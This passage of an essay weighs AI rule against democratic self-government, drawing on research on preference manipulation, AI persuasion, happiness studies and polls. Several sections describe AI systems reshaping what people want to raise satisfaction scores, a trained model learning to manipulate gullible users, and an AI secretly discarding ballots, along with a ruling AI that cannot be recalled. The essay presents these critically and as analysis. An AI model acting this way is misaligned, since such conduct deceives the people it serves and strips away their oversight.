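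The childcare scandal doesn't show that democracies are good at protecting people from bad algorithms, because an elected parliament passed the law, human officials enforced it, and judges agreed with them for years. Publishing the algorithm wouldn't have helped the mother who owed €12,000 because of a missing €200, since the problem was the law itself. A good AI might never have adopted such a harsh rule, or might have dropped it after the first hundred complaints.

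But the people who ended the scandal could act without the tax authority's agreement. Journalists could publish what it had hidden, judges could overrule it, and members of parliament could bring down the ministers in charge. The managed society has journalists too, but they could only inform the AI. If it read their articles and sincerely concluded that the rule prevented enough fraud to be worth keeping, the parents would have no one else to appeal to.

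## Happiness produced by shaping what people want

A government can end complaints by fixing the problems people complain about or by getting people to stop minding them. The second is often easier, and the description of the managed society doesn't rule it out. People in that society sincerely rate their lives 8 or 9, which could be because the AI has given them what they wanted or because it has taught them to be content with what they have.

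### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose people in a town wait six weeks to see a doctor and think one week would be reasonable. Their satisfaction is 10 minus the gap in weeks between the two, so it is 5. The AI has £4 million to spend. Hiring enough doctors to cut the wait by a week costs £2 million. For £500,000, the AI can instead get people to accept a wait one week longer as reasonable, by sending them well-chosen messages about how hard doctors work and how many illnesses clear up on their own.

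| What the AI does | Actual wait | Wait people consider reasonable | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 weeks | 1 week | 5 |
| Spends £4 million on doctors | 4 weeks | 1 week | 7 |
| Spends £2.5 million on messages | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 |

An AI that scores options only by satisfaction chooses the messages, which leaves £1.5 million to spend on changing people's minds about the buses. It does this without being told to manipulate anyone, because messages are the cheaper way to raise the score, and it would hire doctors instead if that were cheaper.

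The AI's designers could add waiting times or deaths to its score, which helps when they know what matters regardless of what people want. But if a village is unhappy because it has no pub, the lack of one may matter only because people want it, and an AI that made them stop wanting it would seem to have solved the problem.

### Scoring wants that the AI can change

Engineers often represent a person's wants by a *reward function*, a rule that gives each of the AI's actions a score, and they usually assume that the rule stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model the score depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. In simplified form, an AI that tries to please people as they are at each moment maximises

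Σ R(θₜ, aₜ), summed over every moment t,

where aₜ is what the AI does at that moment. It can raise the total by choosing better actions, or by moving people into a state of mind in which they give higher scores.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the running total is −100 after one, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximizes the total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, and after the change he will be glad it did.

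Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose wants should count, and find problems with all of them. An AI that serves the wants Bob ends up with can change him in any way. One that serves his original wants won't turn him into a conspiracy theorist, but if he is one when it starts, it will keep him one even if he later changes his mind. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of Bob would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing, and in his case no action passes that test. Carroll and colleagues don't want to ban all influence, because people use tutors and therapists to change themselves.

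Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because a misleading headline can bring a reward with the first click. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the formal work to a 2022 study of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. That study showed how these systems gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

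Experiments with language models suggest that this can happen in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to earn approval from users simulated by another language model. When some of these users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward this, it learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else sensible advice. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that an average satisfaction score can hide what is happening to a small minority, though it doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

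### Sour grapes

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, gives the classic account of *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare is just getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by going without, because he no longer wants the grapes. Elster thought this was a serious problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies its members' wants.

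He didn't object to every such change. A runner who loses a leg may deliberately take up the piano and come to love it. She knows what she is doing and why, while the fox changes his mind without noticing. One rough test is to put the grapes within reach and see whether the fox wants them again. The equivalent test for the inhabitants of the managed society would be to let them govern themselves for a while, which the AI has no obligation to do.

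Aldous Huxley imagined an extreme version of this idea in *Brave New World* (1932). His World State grows its citizens in bottles and prepares each one for a caste. Nurses give babies electric shocks so they grow up disliking books and flowers, and recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Adults take a drug called soma whenever they feel low. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's ten Controllers, explains that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

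Readers may be reacting to the shocks and the castes as much as to the contentment. But even if an AI shaped people's wants gently, treated everyone alike, and left nobody stunted, people would approve of it whatever it did, so their approval would not be evidence that it governed well. A restaurant that could alter its customers' taste buds would get five stars for any meal. If the AI in the managed society shapes what people want, the surveys in which they rate their lives 8 or 9 are about as uninformative as that restaurant's reviews.

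That is an objection to the evidence, and a hedonist (someone who thinks only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly) can accept it. If the inhabitants really feel wonderful, the hedonist sees no reason to care how they came to feel that way.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against hedonism. The machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes at length, you choose whether to enter for the rest of your life. You would forget having entered, and everyone else could enter too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Most people say no. Nozick inferred that we want to do things, not just have the experience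 of doing them.

This argument succeeds only if it explains people's answers better than rival explanations do. One rival is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for it by telling students to imagine that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

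| The choice | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | About 24 students | 50% |
| Stay in, or wake up to a life unlike the one you know | About 24 students | 59% |
| Boris, who would be happier in the machine | About 80 students | 54.5% |
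| Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 people online | 10% |

The answers clearly depend on where people imagine themselves to be. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that biases of this kind undermine Nozick's conclusion. But he had only about 24 students per version, so his percentages are rough, and anyone might choose a pleasant illusion over prison. Rowland's explanation seems better. He thinks most people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up some reality for enough pleasure. When the machine offered no extra happiness, 73 of his 81 respondents chose real life.

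Other details weaken the original result. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's version ignored its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break. In a later survey, 42% of 140 Americans thought they should enter (Weijers 2019, *There's No Place Like Home*). In a second group, who were told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. Much of what people value in reality seems to be the other people in it.

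People in the managed society have real marriages and jobs, so even if Nozick was right about the experience machine, his argument doesn't directly count against that society. A closer comparison is a pill that changes how you feel without changing what you perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which 53% accepted such a pill, compared with 29% who accepted the machine.

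Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would make you whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. These are more like an AI ruler. He thought the most disturbing thing about all such machines was "their living of our lives for us". The inhabitants of an AI-run society might have the same complaint, but he gave little argument for it beyond the reaction he expected from readers.

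In the surveys, people who imagine living outside the machine mostly want to stay outside, and many who imagine living inside want to stay inside. So if people brought up under an AI said they would hate to go back to elections, this would be weak evidence that they were better off. Our own reluctance to give up elections is weak evidence that we are better off with them, for the same reason.

### Mill's good despot

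In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill discussed a common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He replied that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good to supervise every branch of government in every district, which an AI might manage. Mill then supposed, for the sake of argument, that such a despot was possible, and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

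Mill thought the subjects of a good despot would become passive, because few people think hard about public questions if their conclusions will have no effect. With nothing to do for their country, they would stop caring about it and turn to their private affairs. Mill contrasted this with serving on a jury or in a parish office, which makes people weigh interests other than their own and apply rules that aren't designed for their benefit. He wrote that under a good despotism, people's minds would be "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication of their own energies", so he expected the despot's subjects to be content.

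Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar future in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that democratic nations would come under a vast, mild power that looked after everyone's security and pleasures. It would care for people as a parent does, but try to keep them children rather than prepare them for adulthood. It would soften and direct their wills without breaking them. Tocqueville thought that losing control over small matters was especially dangerous, because small daily decisions give people practice in governing themselves. He doubted that occasional elections would help much, since people who had lost that habit would be bad at choosing their rulers. If he was right, people who set an AI's goals once every ten years and left everything else to it might get steadily worse at setting the goals.

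Neither writer had much evidence beyond history and observation. *The Solved World*, a recent essay on life under a benevolent superintelligence, draws on research suggesting that people lose motivation when their actions stop making a difference. It acknowledges that controlled studies are weak evidence about the fate of a civilisation. People in the managed society would still bring up children, run cafés and fall out with their business partners, so many of their actions would still make a difference. But they would lose practice in deciding, with people they didn't choose, matters that affect strangers. Many citizens of existing democracies also get very little of that practice.

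### Whether this is an argument from results

Mill's argument is largely instrumental. He thought a government should be judged partly by whether it improves the people it governs, and he accepted despotism over peoples he considered too backward to govern themselves, provided it improved them. An instrumentalist can therefore count active, public-spirited citizens as a good result, as Arneson does.

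The AI could then try to produce such citizens by setting up town councils with real budgets and stepping in only to prevent disasters. *The Solved World* objects that these councils would be "managed spaces within a managed world", because the AI would have decided how much freedom was good for people. But children get stronger in playgrounds, which are managed spaces too. If the councils kept people thoughtful and energetic, Mill's argument would give no further reason to let people have the final say over anything else. His argument supports giving people decisions with real consequences, and how many they need is partly an empirical question.

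Elster's complaint is harder to treat this way because it concerns where a want came from. Suppose two women both favour closing a clinic, and are equally happy, informed and energetic. One changed her mind after arguing with her sister, and the other because the AI had spent a year choosing what she read in order to change it. If their futures will be the same, future results can't explain why the second woman has a grievance. An instrumentalist could add "having wants of one's own" to the list of good results, but an AI that shaped people's wants would then do badly on it, just as it would on self-government.

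### Moving political opinions

Mill also argued that if a good despot allows a free press, the public will form opinions about how he governs, and sooner or later most people will disagree with him. If he gives way, he stops being a despot and becomes something like a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he has to silence or ignore them, and they will resent it.

An AI might avoid this trap by changing people's minds. Elster's doubt that rulers could deliberately make their subjects want particular things was reasonable in 1983 but is less so now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and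 rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours, with the chance to win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

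AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for theirs. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing false claims. People's scepticism would therefore do little to stop an AI ruler from misleading them, at least in a single conversation.

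The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing one policy with a stranger, and changing someone's view of a policy is very different from changing what they want out of life. But a government that ran the clinics and answered every complaint would have far more than 14 minutes with each person. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

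### Schools, parties and advertisements

A supporter of AI rule can reply that nobody's wants are entirely their own. Parents teach children what to admire, schools teach history from a national point of view, advertisers have persuaded millions of people to want a particular brand of trainers, and political parties spend heavily on changing minds. If all this is compatible with democracy, it seems unfair to object when an AI does the same, especially if it is more truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political persuasion is selective or misleading, and that some of the AI models they tested were more accurate than the humans.

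One common answer is that AI can tailor its message to each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) contrasts this with advertising and propaganda, which must appeal to many people at once, and warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes. That could become a serious problem, but good salesmen also tailor their messages, so the difference is one of degree. In Hackenburg's experiments, the volume of information seems to have explained most of the AI's advantage.

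Competition matters more. A voter who hears one party's case for a tax will usually hear another party's case against it, and at school a teenager can get away from his parents' opinions. People in the managed society can publish what they like, so the AI would have opponents, but they would offer little competition if it could out-argue them all in private conversations with every citizen at once. Something similar could happen in a democracy if one company controlled the most persuasive systems and decided which positions they argued for.

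Designers could also limit how much an AI changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift, both measured against how the person would have developed otherwise. Both caps are necessary. With only the first, an AI could raise the wait people consider reasonable by half a week each year, taking it from one week to six in ten years. The proposal also needs a baseline for measuring these shifts, which might be minimal interference in some settings and a human tutor's influence in education.

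Schools in a democracy differ most from an AI ruler in how the baseline and the caps are chosen. An elected government that writes the history syllabus also shapes its future voters, and some governments have abused this badly. But opponents can campaign against the syllabus, and the next government can rewrite it. In the managed society, the AI would decide how far to change people and then take their satisfaction as evidence that it had decided well.

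## Experiments and surveys on the value of having a say

The views of people whose wants an AI had shaped would be poor evidence of what a vote is worth, so it is better to study people who can still vote. Economists have compared voters' happiness under different political rules and tested in laboratories what people will give up to make a decision themselves.

Suppose two streets get identical speed bumps, but residents of one street voted for theirs, while the council installed the others without asking. If the residents who voted are happier with their bumps, the difference is *procedural utility*, the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its outcome.

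### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Switzerland is a good place to study procedural utility because its 26 cantons share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can propose a law or force a referendum. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, used interviews in which about 6,000 Swiss residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. They scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6, based on factors such as how many signatures citizens need to force a vote. After adjusting for income, age, employment and other circumstances, they found that people were happier in cantons with higher scores. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave their lives the top rating.

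Direct democracy might make people happier because it produces better policies or because people enjoy having a say. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) compared Swiss citizens with foreigners to separate these explanations. Foreigners in a canton use the same roads and hospitals as citizens but generally can't vote in its referendums.

| Average life satisfaction | Canton with few referendums | Canton with many referendums | Gain |
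|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 8.0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Foreigners | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

Foreigners have no say, so their gain of 0.1 can come only from the policies. If the policies are worth the same to citizens, the other 0.3 of the citizens' 0.4 gain must come from having a say. Foreigners are less happy to begin with, but this doesn't affect the result because the comparison uses only the gains.

In the data, citizens gained more than foreigners, and Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to procedural utility. They also concluded in *Beyond Outcomes* that people got more procedural utility from having the right to take part than from taking part. If that is correct, someone who never overrides her AI delegate may still benefit from being able to override it.

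The weak point is the assumption that citizens and foreigners benefit equally from the policies. Citizens might use referendums to help themselves at foreigners' expense. In many Swiss municipalities, for example, voters used to decide which immigrants could become citizens. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied about 1,400 municipalities and found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once elected councils took over these decisions. Foreigners may therefore gain less from direct democracy partly because voters are harder on them, in which case some of the 0.3 in the table would come from policy after all.

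### French speakers and German speakers

Cantons also differ in language. French-speaking Geneva scored lowest on Frey and Stutzer's index of direct democracy, and German-speaking Basel-Landschaft scored highest. If French speakers tend to rate their lives lower for reasons unrelated to politics, direct democracy will seem to make people happier even if it has no effect.

Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, tested this with new data from the Swiss Household Panel, which follows the same households over time. After controlling for language, they found no robust link between direct democracy in a canton and its residents' satisfaction with life.

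There may still be an effect. There are only 26 cantons, and the German-speaking ones generally have more direct democracy, so it is hard to separate the influence of language from that of referendums. But the claim that direct democracy makes people happier needs evidence that holds up in the comparison, and the Swiss evidence mostly hasn't.

Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter reached a similar conclusion with a survey from 2006. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* distinguishes satisfaction with life from satisfaction with how democracy works, and finds very little evidence that the two go together. Direct democracy had no substantial effect on happiness. It seemed to make people more satisfied with democracy, but the benefit came from using the rights rather than just having them, the reverse of what Frey and Stutzer had found. Stadelmann-Steffen told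 Swissinfo that the original happiness findings were "not really robust". She thinks politics is secondary in most people's lives, so it would be surprising if referendums had much effect on how they feel about their lives.

*Satisfaction With Democracy*, another study of regional direct democracy, found that it doesn't generally make people more satisfied with their political system, but it does narrow the gap in satisfaction between people whose side won the last election and people whose side lost. This is possibly because a referendum gives the losers another chance to win something. A complaints service run by an AI might also make people feel they had another chance, at least if it sometimes upheld their complaints.

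All these studies compare places that are already democracies. Someone in Geneva has fewer chances to force a referendum than someone in Basel-Landschaft, but she can still vote out her government. Losing the right to vote altogether might make her much less happy, even if extra referendums wouldn't make her any happier. Laboratory experiments can at least compare a group that decides for itself with one that doesn't.

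### The same rule, chosen or imposed

In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested whether people respond differently to a rule when they have voted for it. They had fewer than 300 students at Brown University play a game in pairs. In a typical version, each player earns 50 points if both cooperate and 40 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she earns 10 and her partner earns 60. Each player therefore earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

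The rule was a fine on anyone who took advantage of a cooperative partner. If the fine cuts the 60 points for doing so to 48, a player who expects her partner to cooperate now does better by cooperating too. But if she expects her partner to refuse, she should still refuse, because she gets 40 points instead of 10. So the fine helps only people who trust each other to respond to it by cooperating.

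The experiment worked as follows:

1. Students in groups of four played ten rounds without the fine.
2. Everyone voted on whether to introduce it.
3. A computer decided at random whether to count the group's votes. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether the group got the fine.
4. The players learned which rule they had and whether it came from the vote or the computer. Then they played ten more rounds.

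In the first round with the fine, about 70% of players cooperated if their group had voted for it, compared with about 50% if the computer had imposed it.

Part of this gap probably exists because groups that vote for a fine contain more cooperative people, who would have behaved better anyway. Researchers who compare self-governing communities with others usually can't rule this out. But in this experiment everyone voted before the computer intervened, so Dal Bó and his colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, roughly 80% cooperated when the vote introduced it and fewer than 60% when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, how the fine was introduced seems to have made little difference.

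People may respect a rule more when it comes from a vote. But players also learn from a successful vote that most of their group wants to cooperate, which is very useful to know in this game. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei (2019) confirmed the original result with a new method, then ran a different experiment in which people worked at a task and nobody's pay depended on how hard the others worked. Voting had no such effect in that experiment, which suggests that learning what others want may matter.

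If the benefit comes from information, an AI could provide it without an election. It could announce that 80% of residents want to sort their recycling and then impose the rule. An AI could also give reasons for its rules, whereas the computer in the experiment chose at random, and people might cooperate more readily with a rule that somebody had thought about. But the participants were students playing for small sums under a rule that lasted a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave after thirty years of rules they had no part in making.

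### What people will pay to stay in charge

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured, in money, how much people value control for its own sake. To do this, they had to exclude the practical reasons people usually have for keeping control. For example, if you refuse to let a colleague choose your hotel, you might value choosing, or you might just expect him to choose badly.

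In one experiment, students in Zurich worked in pairs. One student in each pair had the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. She could keep this right or pass it to her partner, whose interests differed somewhat from hers. Before she knew how much effort her partner would put in, she had to name the minimum she would require to pass the right on.

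Her answer identified two gambles she considered equally good, one with her in charge and one with her partner in charge. Later, the researchers had her put a price on gambles with the same prizes and odds, but with no decision for anyone to make. If she had placed no value on being in charge, she should have given both gambles the same price.

Suppose she now values the gamble from keeping control at £9 and the gamble from passing it on at £10.50. She had treated them as equal when she could make the decision, so being in charge must have been worth the £1.50 difference, or about 17% of £9. The average premium in the experiment was also about 17%. Most participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

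This is stronger evidence than the Swiss surveys, because people gave up money instead of just reporting their feelings. But the right they paid for was very different from a vote. One person had sole control, and her decision affected both her own earnings and her partner's. She may have enjoyed choosing, disliked being under her partner's control, or liked having power over him, and we can't tell which from the result. Only the dislike of being under his control sounds much like Pettit's complaint about masters, and a wish for power over others is hardly an argument for democracy.

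If the value of a decision right shrinks in proportion to your share of it, one vote among a million is worth practically nothing. People might value a share in a common decision for other reasons, such as those philosophers of joint authorship give, but this experiment didn't measure that. The experiment also used a human partner, and some people might mind less, and others more, if an AI made the choice.

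### Polls on AI in place of politicians

Pollsters asked 1,496 likely American voters under 40 whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025). Of those who answered, 41% supported this, 49% opposed it and 10% weren't sure.

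The question began with a reminder that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, which probably raised support. It didn't specify whether anyone could take the power back. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and one of its directors called the results "stunning" and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among young people. So the sponsor had a reason to welcome a high number, even though it disliked what the number meant.

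The poll also asked whether an AI should determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property. Overall, 36% said yes, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Support was 29% among white voters, 46% among black voters and 50% among Hispanic voters. Figures for smaller groups are less reliable, but the gap is large. The poll didn't ask respondents for their reasons, but one guess is that people who think existing institutions have treated them badly may feel they have less to lose.

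Other polls asked whether people trust AI's judgement, or whether they would like to live under it. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make different kinds of decision. In September 2026, the research centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about human control, and the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported the result in *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as a success, and Teslo (2026) published some of the answers in *Building an unpopular world*.

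| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | Giving an AI authority over most public policy | 41% for, 49% against |
| YouGov | Trusting AI to "make ethical decisions" | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| YouGov | Trusting AI to "make unbiased decisions" | 32% a great deal or a fair amount, 56% not much or not at all |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control | About 81% very important |
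| Blue Rose | Having humans make all major decisions | 68% for |
| Blue Rose | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against |
| Blue Rose | Living like AI's well-cared-for "pet dogs" | About two thirds against |

The question about pets comes closest to Sparrow's picture of life under a friendly AI. According to Koenfucius, it described a blissful life with no material worries, in which AI would do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions. Most people turned this down. He also describes the superintelligence that about six in ten rejected as benevolent and preventing harm, so those people weren't just objecting to a cruel machine.

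Still, describing people as pets makes them more likely to say no. A question about "a society in which AI handles the burdens of government" might get a more favorable answer. In the pet scenario, people lose their work as well as their say, and 65% of the same sample opposed a world without work. People in the managed society keep their jobs, so some who wouldn't live as pets might accept it.

Critics have accused Blue Rose of slanting an earlier survey on AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, complains that the firm led with the 69% of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The firm reported further down that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. It also showed people a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure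 that ITIF says has no credible basis. These criticisms are fair and are a reason to read the later survey's questions carefully, but they don't show that its results are wrong.

Polls by other organisations point in the same direction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll also found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people were much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. So far, getting used to AI tools doesn't seem to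 have made most people want AI to rule them.

Young people's answers are harder to reconcile. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of Americans under 30 said in the October poll that AI is bad for society. Yet in the Rasmussen poll a year earlier, 41% of voters under 40 would have let AI run most public policy. Opinion may have changed in between, but people can also distrust AI and still trust Congress less.

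Support also varies between countries. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an algorithm. About two thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while about two thirds of people in Britain were against. The answers again mix two opinions, since anyone who wants fewer politicians has a reason to say yes.

None of these polls isolates the value of having a say. To do that, pollsters could describe the same well-run city to everyone, with the same taxes, clinics and average happiness, but tell half the respondents that residents can overrule the AI and the other half that residents can't. If the two groups gave different answers, the difference would come from control and not from fear of bad government, provided people believed the description. Some respondents probably wouldn't believe it, as in the surveys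 about the experience machine.

### How much politics people want

People who want a say may not want to spend much time using it. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans would rather be less involved in politics. Their main evidence was a 1998 national survey and a set of group discussions. In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they would "stop talking and just take action". Almost a third thought government would run better if decisions were left to unelected, independent experts, and about as many said the same of successful business people.

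Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think many Americans believe that everyone wants roughly the same things, so political argument looks like pointless bickering, and that politicians mainly look after themselves. They don't think these people admire experts very much. Such people would accept almost any competent decision-maker who had nothing to gain. An AI that owns no property, needs no donations and doesn't argue in public would suit them well.

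Hibbing and Theiss-Morse chose the title *Stealth Democracy* because a stealth aircraft is still there when you can't see it. The people they describe want to be able to ignore democracy until something goes seriously wrong, but they also want to know that they could step in. The managed society would let them ignore politics but not step in, so their dislike of politics isn't a reason to think they would accept it.

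The dislike may also be a reaction to politics as it is currently practised. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, asked Americans whether they would take part in discussions about policy, and invited some of them to real online sessions with their members of Congress. Many more were willing than *Stealth Democracy* would suggest, including many who were put off by ordinary party politics.

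Frey and Stutzer's finding that rights matter more than participation would fit the people described in *Stealth Democracy*, while Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter's opposite finding would fit those who turned up to question their representatives. Both kinds of people are probably common.

### Wanting a say and having a right to one

An instrumentalist can accept this evidence and count people's enjoyment of having a say as one more good result. Suppose bringing back elections would raise average life satisfaction by 0.3 because people like voting, but lower it by 0.5 because policies would be worse. The instrumentalist would keep the AI, but she would bring back elections if worse policies lowered satisfaction by only 0.2. If the inhabitants of the managed society miss voting, their high ratings should already reflect that.

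The AI might let people enjoy voting without giving up any power. It could hold elections, secretly discard the ballots and announce whatever result it thought best. As long as nobody found out, people would be just as pleased to have voted. In Dal Bó's experiment, too, players could respond only to what they believed about where the rule had come from. But most of us would say the AI had cheated the voters in the rigged election of something. If so, they lost something other than the pleasure of voting.

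Economists sometimes say that results like the 17% premium show that control has "intrinsic" value, meaning that people want it for its own sake. It doesn't follow that control is worth having for its own sake, or that anyone has a right to it. A feudal lord may have valued his power over his tenants far beyond the rent it brought him, but that gave him no right to keep it. Widespread preferences can still be some evidence that control is worth having. If people who have thought carefully about AI rule keep rejecting it, even when they accept that it would make them happy, a philosopher who says they would lose nothing should at least explain why those people disagree. Quick answers to a pollster are much weaker evidence.

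Finding that people didn't care about having a say wouldn't settle the question either. In 1909 opponents of votes for women presented the British parliament with a petition with more than 300,000 signatures, many of them women's. Even if most British women had signed it, the others could still have had a right to vote. Likewise, if the 49% of young American voters who opposed an AI government have a right to a say, they wouldn't lose it if a later poll found only 30% opposed.

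## How much an AI could run while people still govern

People with a right to a say in government don't have to use it on every decision, such as how to set bus timetables. Elected governments already leave most decisions to officials, judges and central bankers, and they could leave many of those decisions to an AI. Whether people would still be governing depends on which powers they kept.

### Six divisions of labour

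The table runs roughly from the least delegation to the most.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who can refuse a decision | Who can dismiss the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI administers laws that people made | Parliament | Officials and courts, case by case | Parliament or the government |
| AI drafts laws and people approve them | Parliament, if it can also ask for different drafts | Parliament, bill by bill | Parliament |
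| AI mediates between citizens | The citizens taking part, on a question someone else usually picks | The same citizens | Whoever runs the discussion |
| An elected AI holds office for a term | Voters broadly, then the AI | The legislature and courts | Voters, at the next election |
| AI forces are loyal to the constitution | Voters and the government they elect | The AI, if it judges an order unconstitutional | Voters, by amending the constitution, if the AI complies |
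| AI governs without recall | The AI, or whoever built it | Nobody | Nobody |

AI soldiers come lower on the list than an AI president, even though they would make less policy, because voters could replace a president after a few years, while an army built to resist improper orders might be very hard to disband.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement (government buying from private firms). He promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Taken at face value, the appointment was a large step towards rule by AI.

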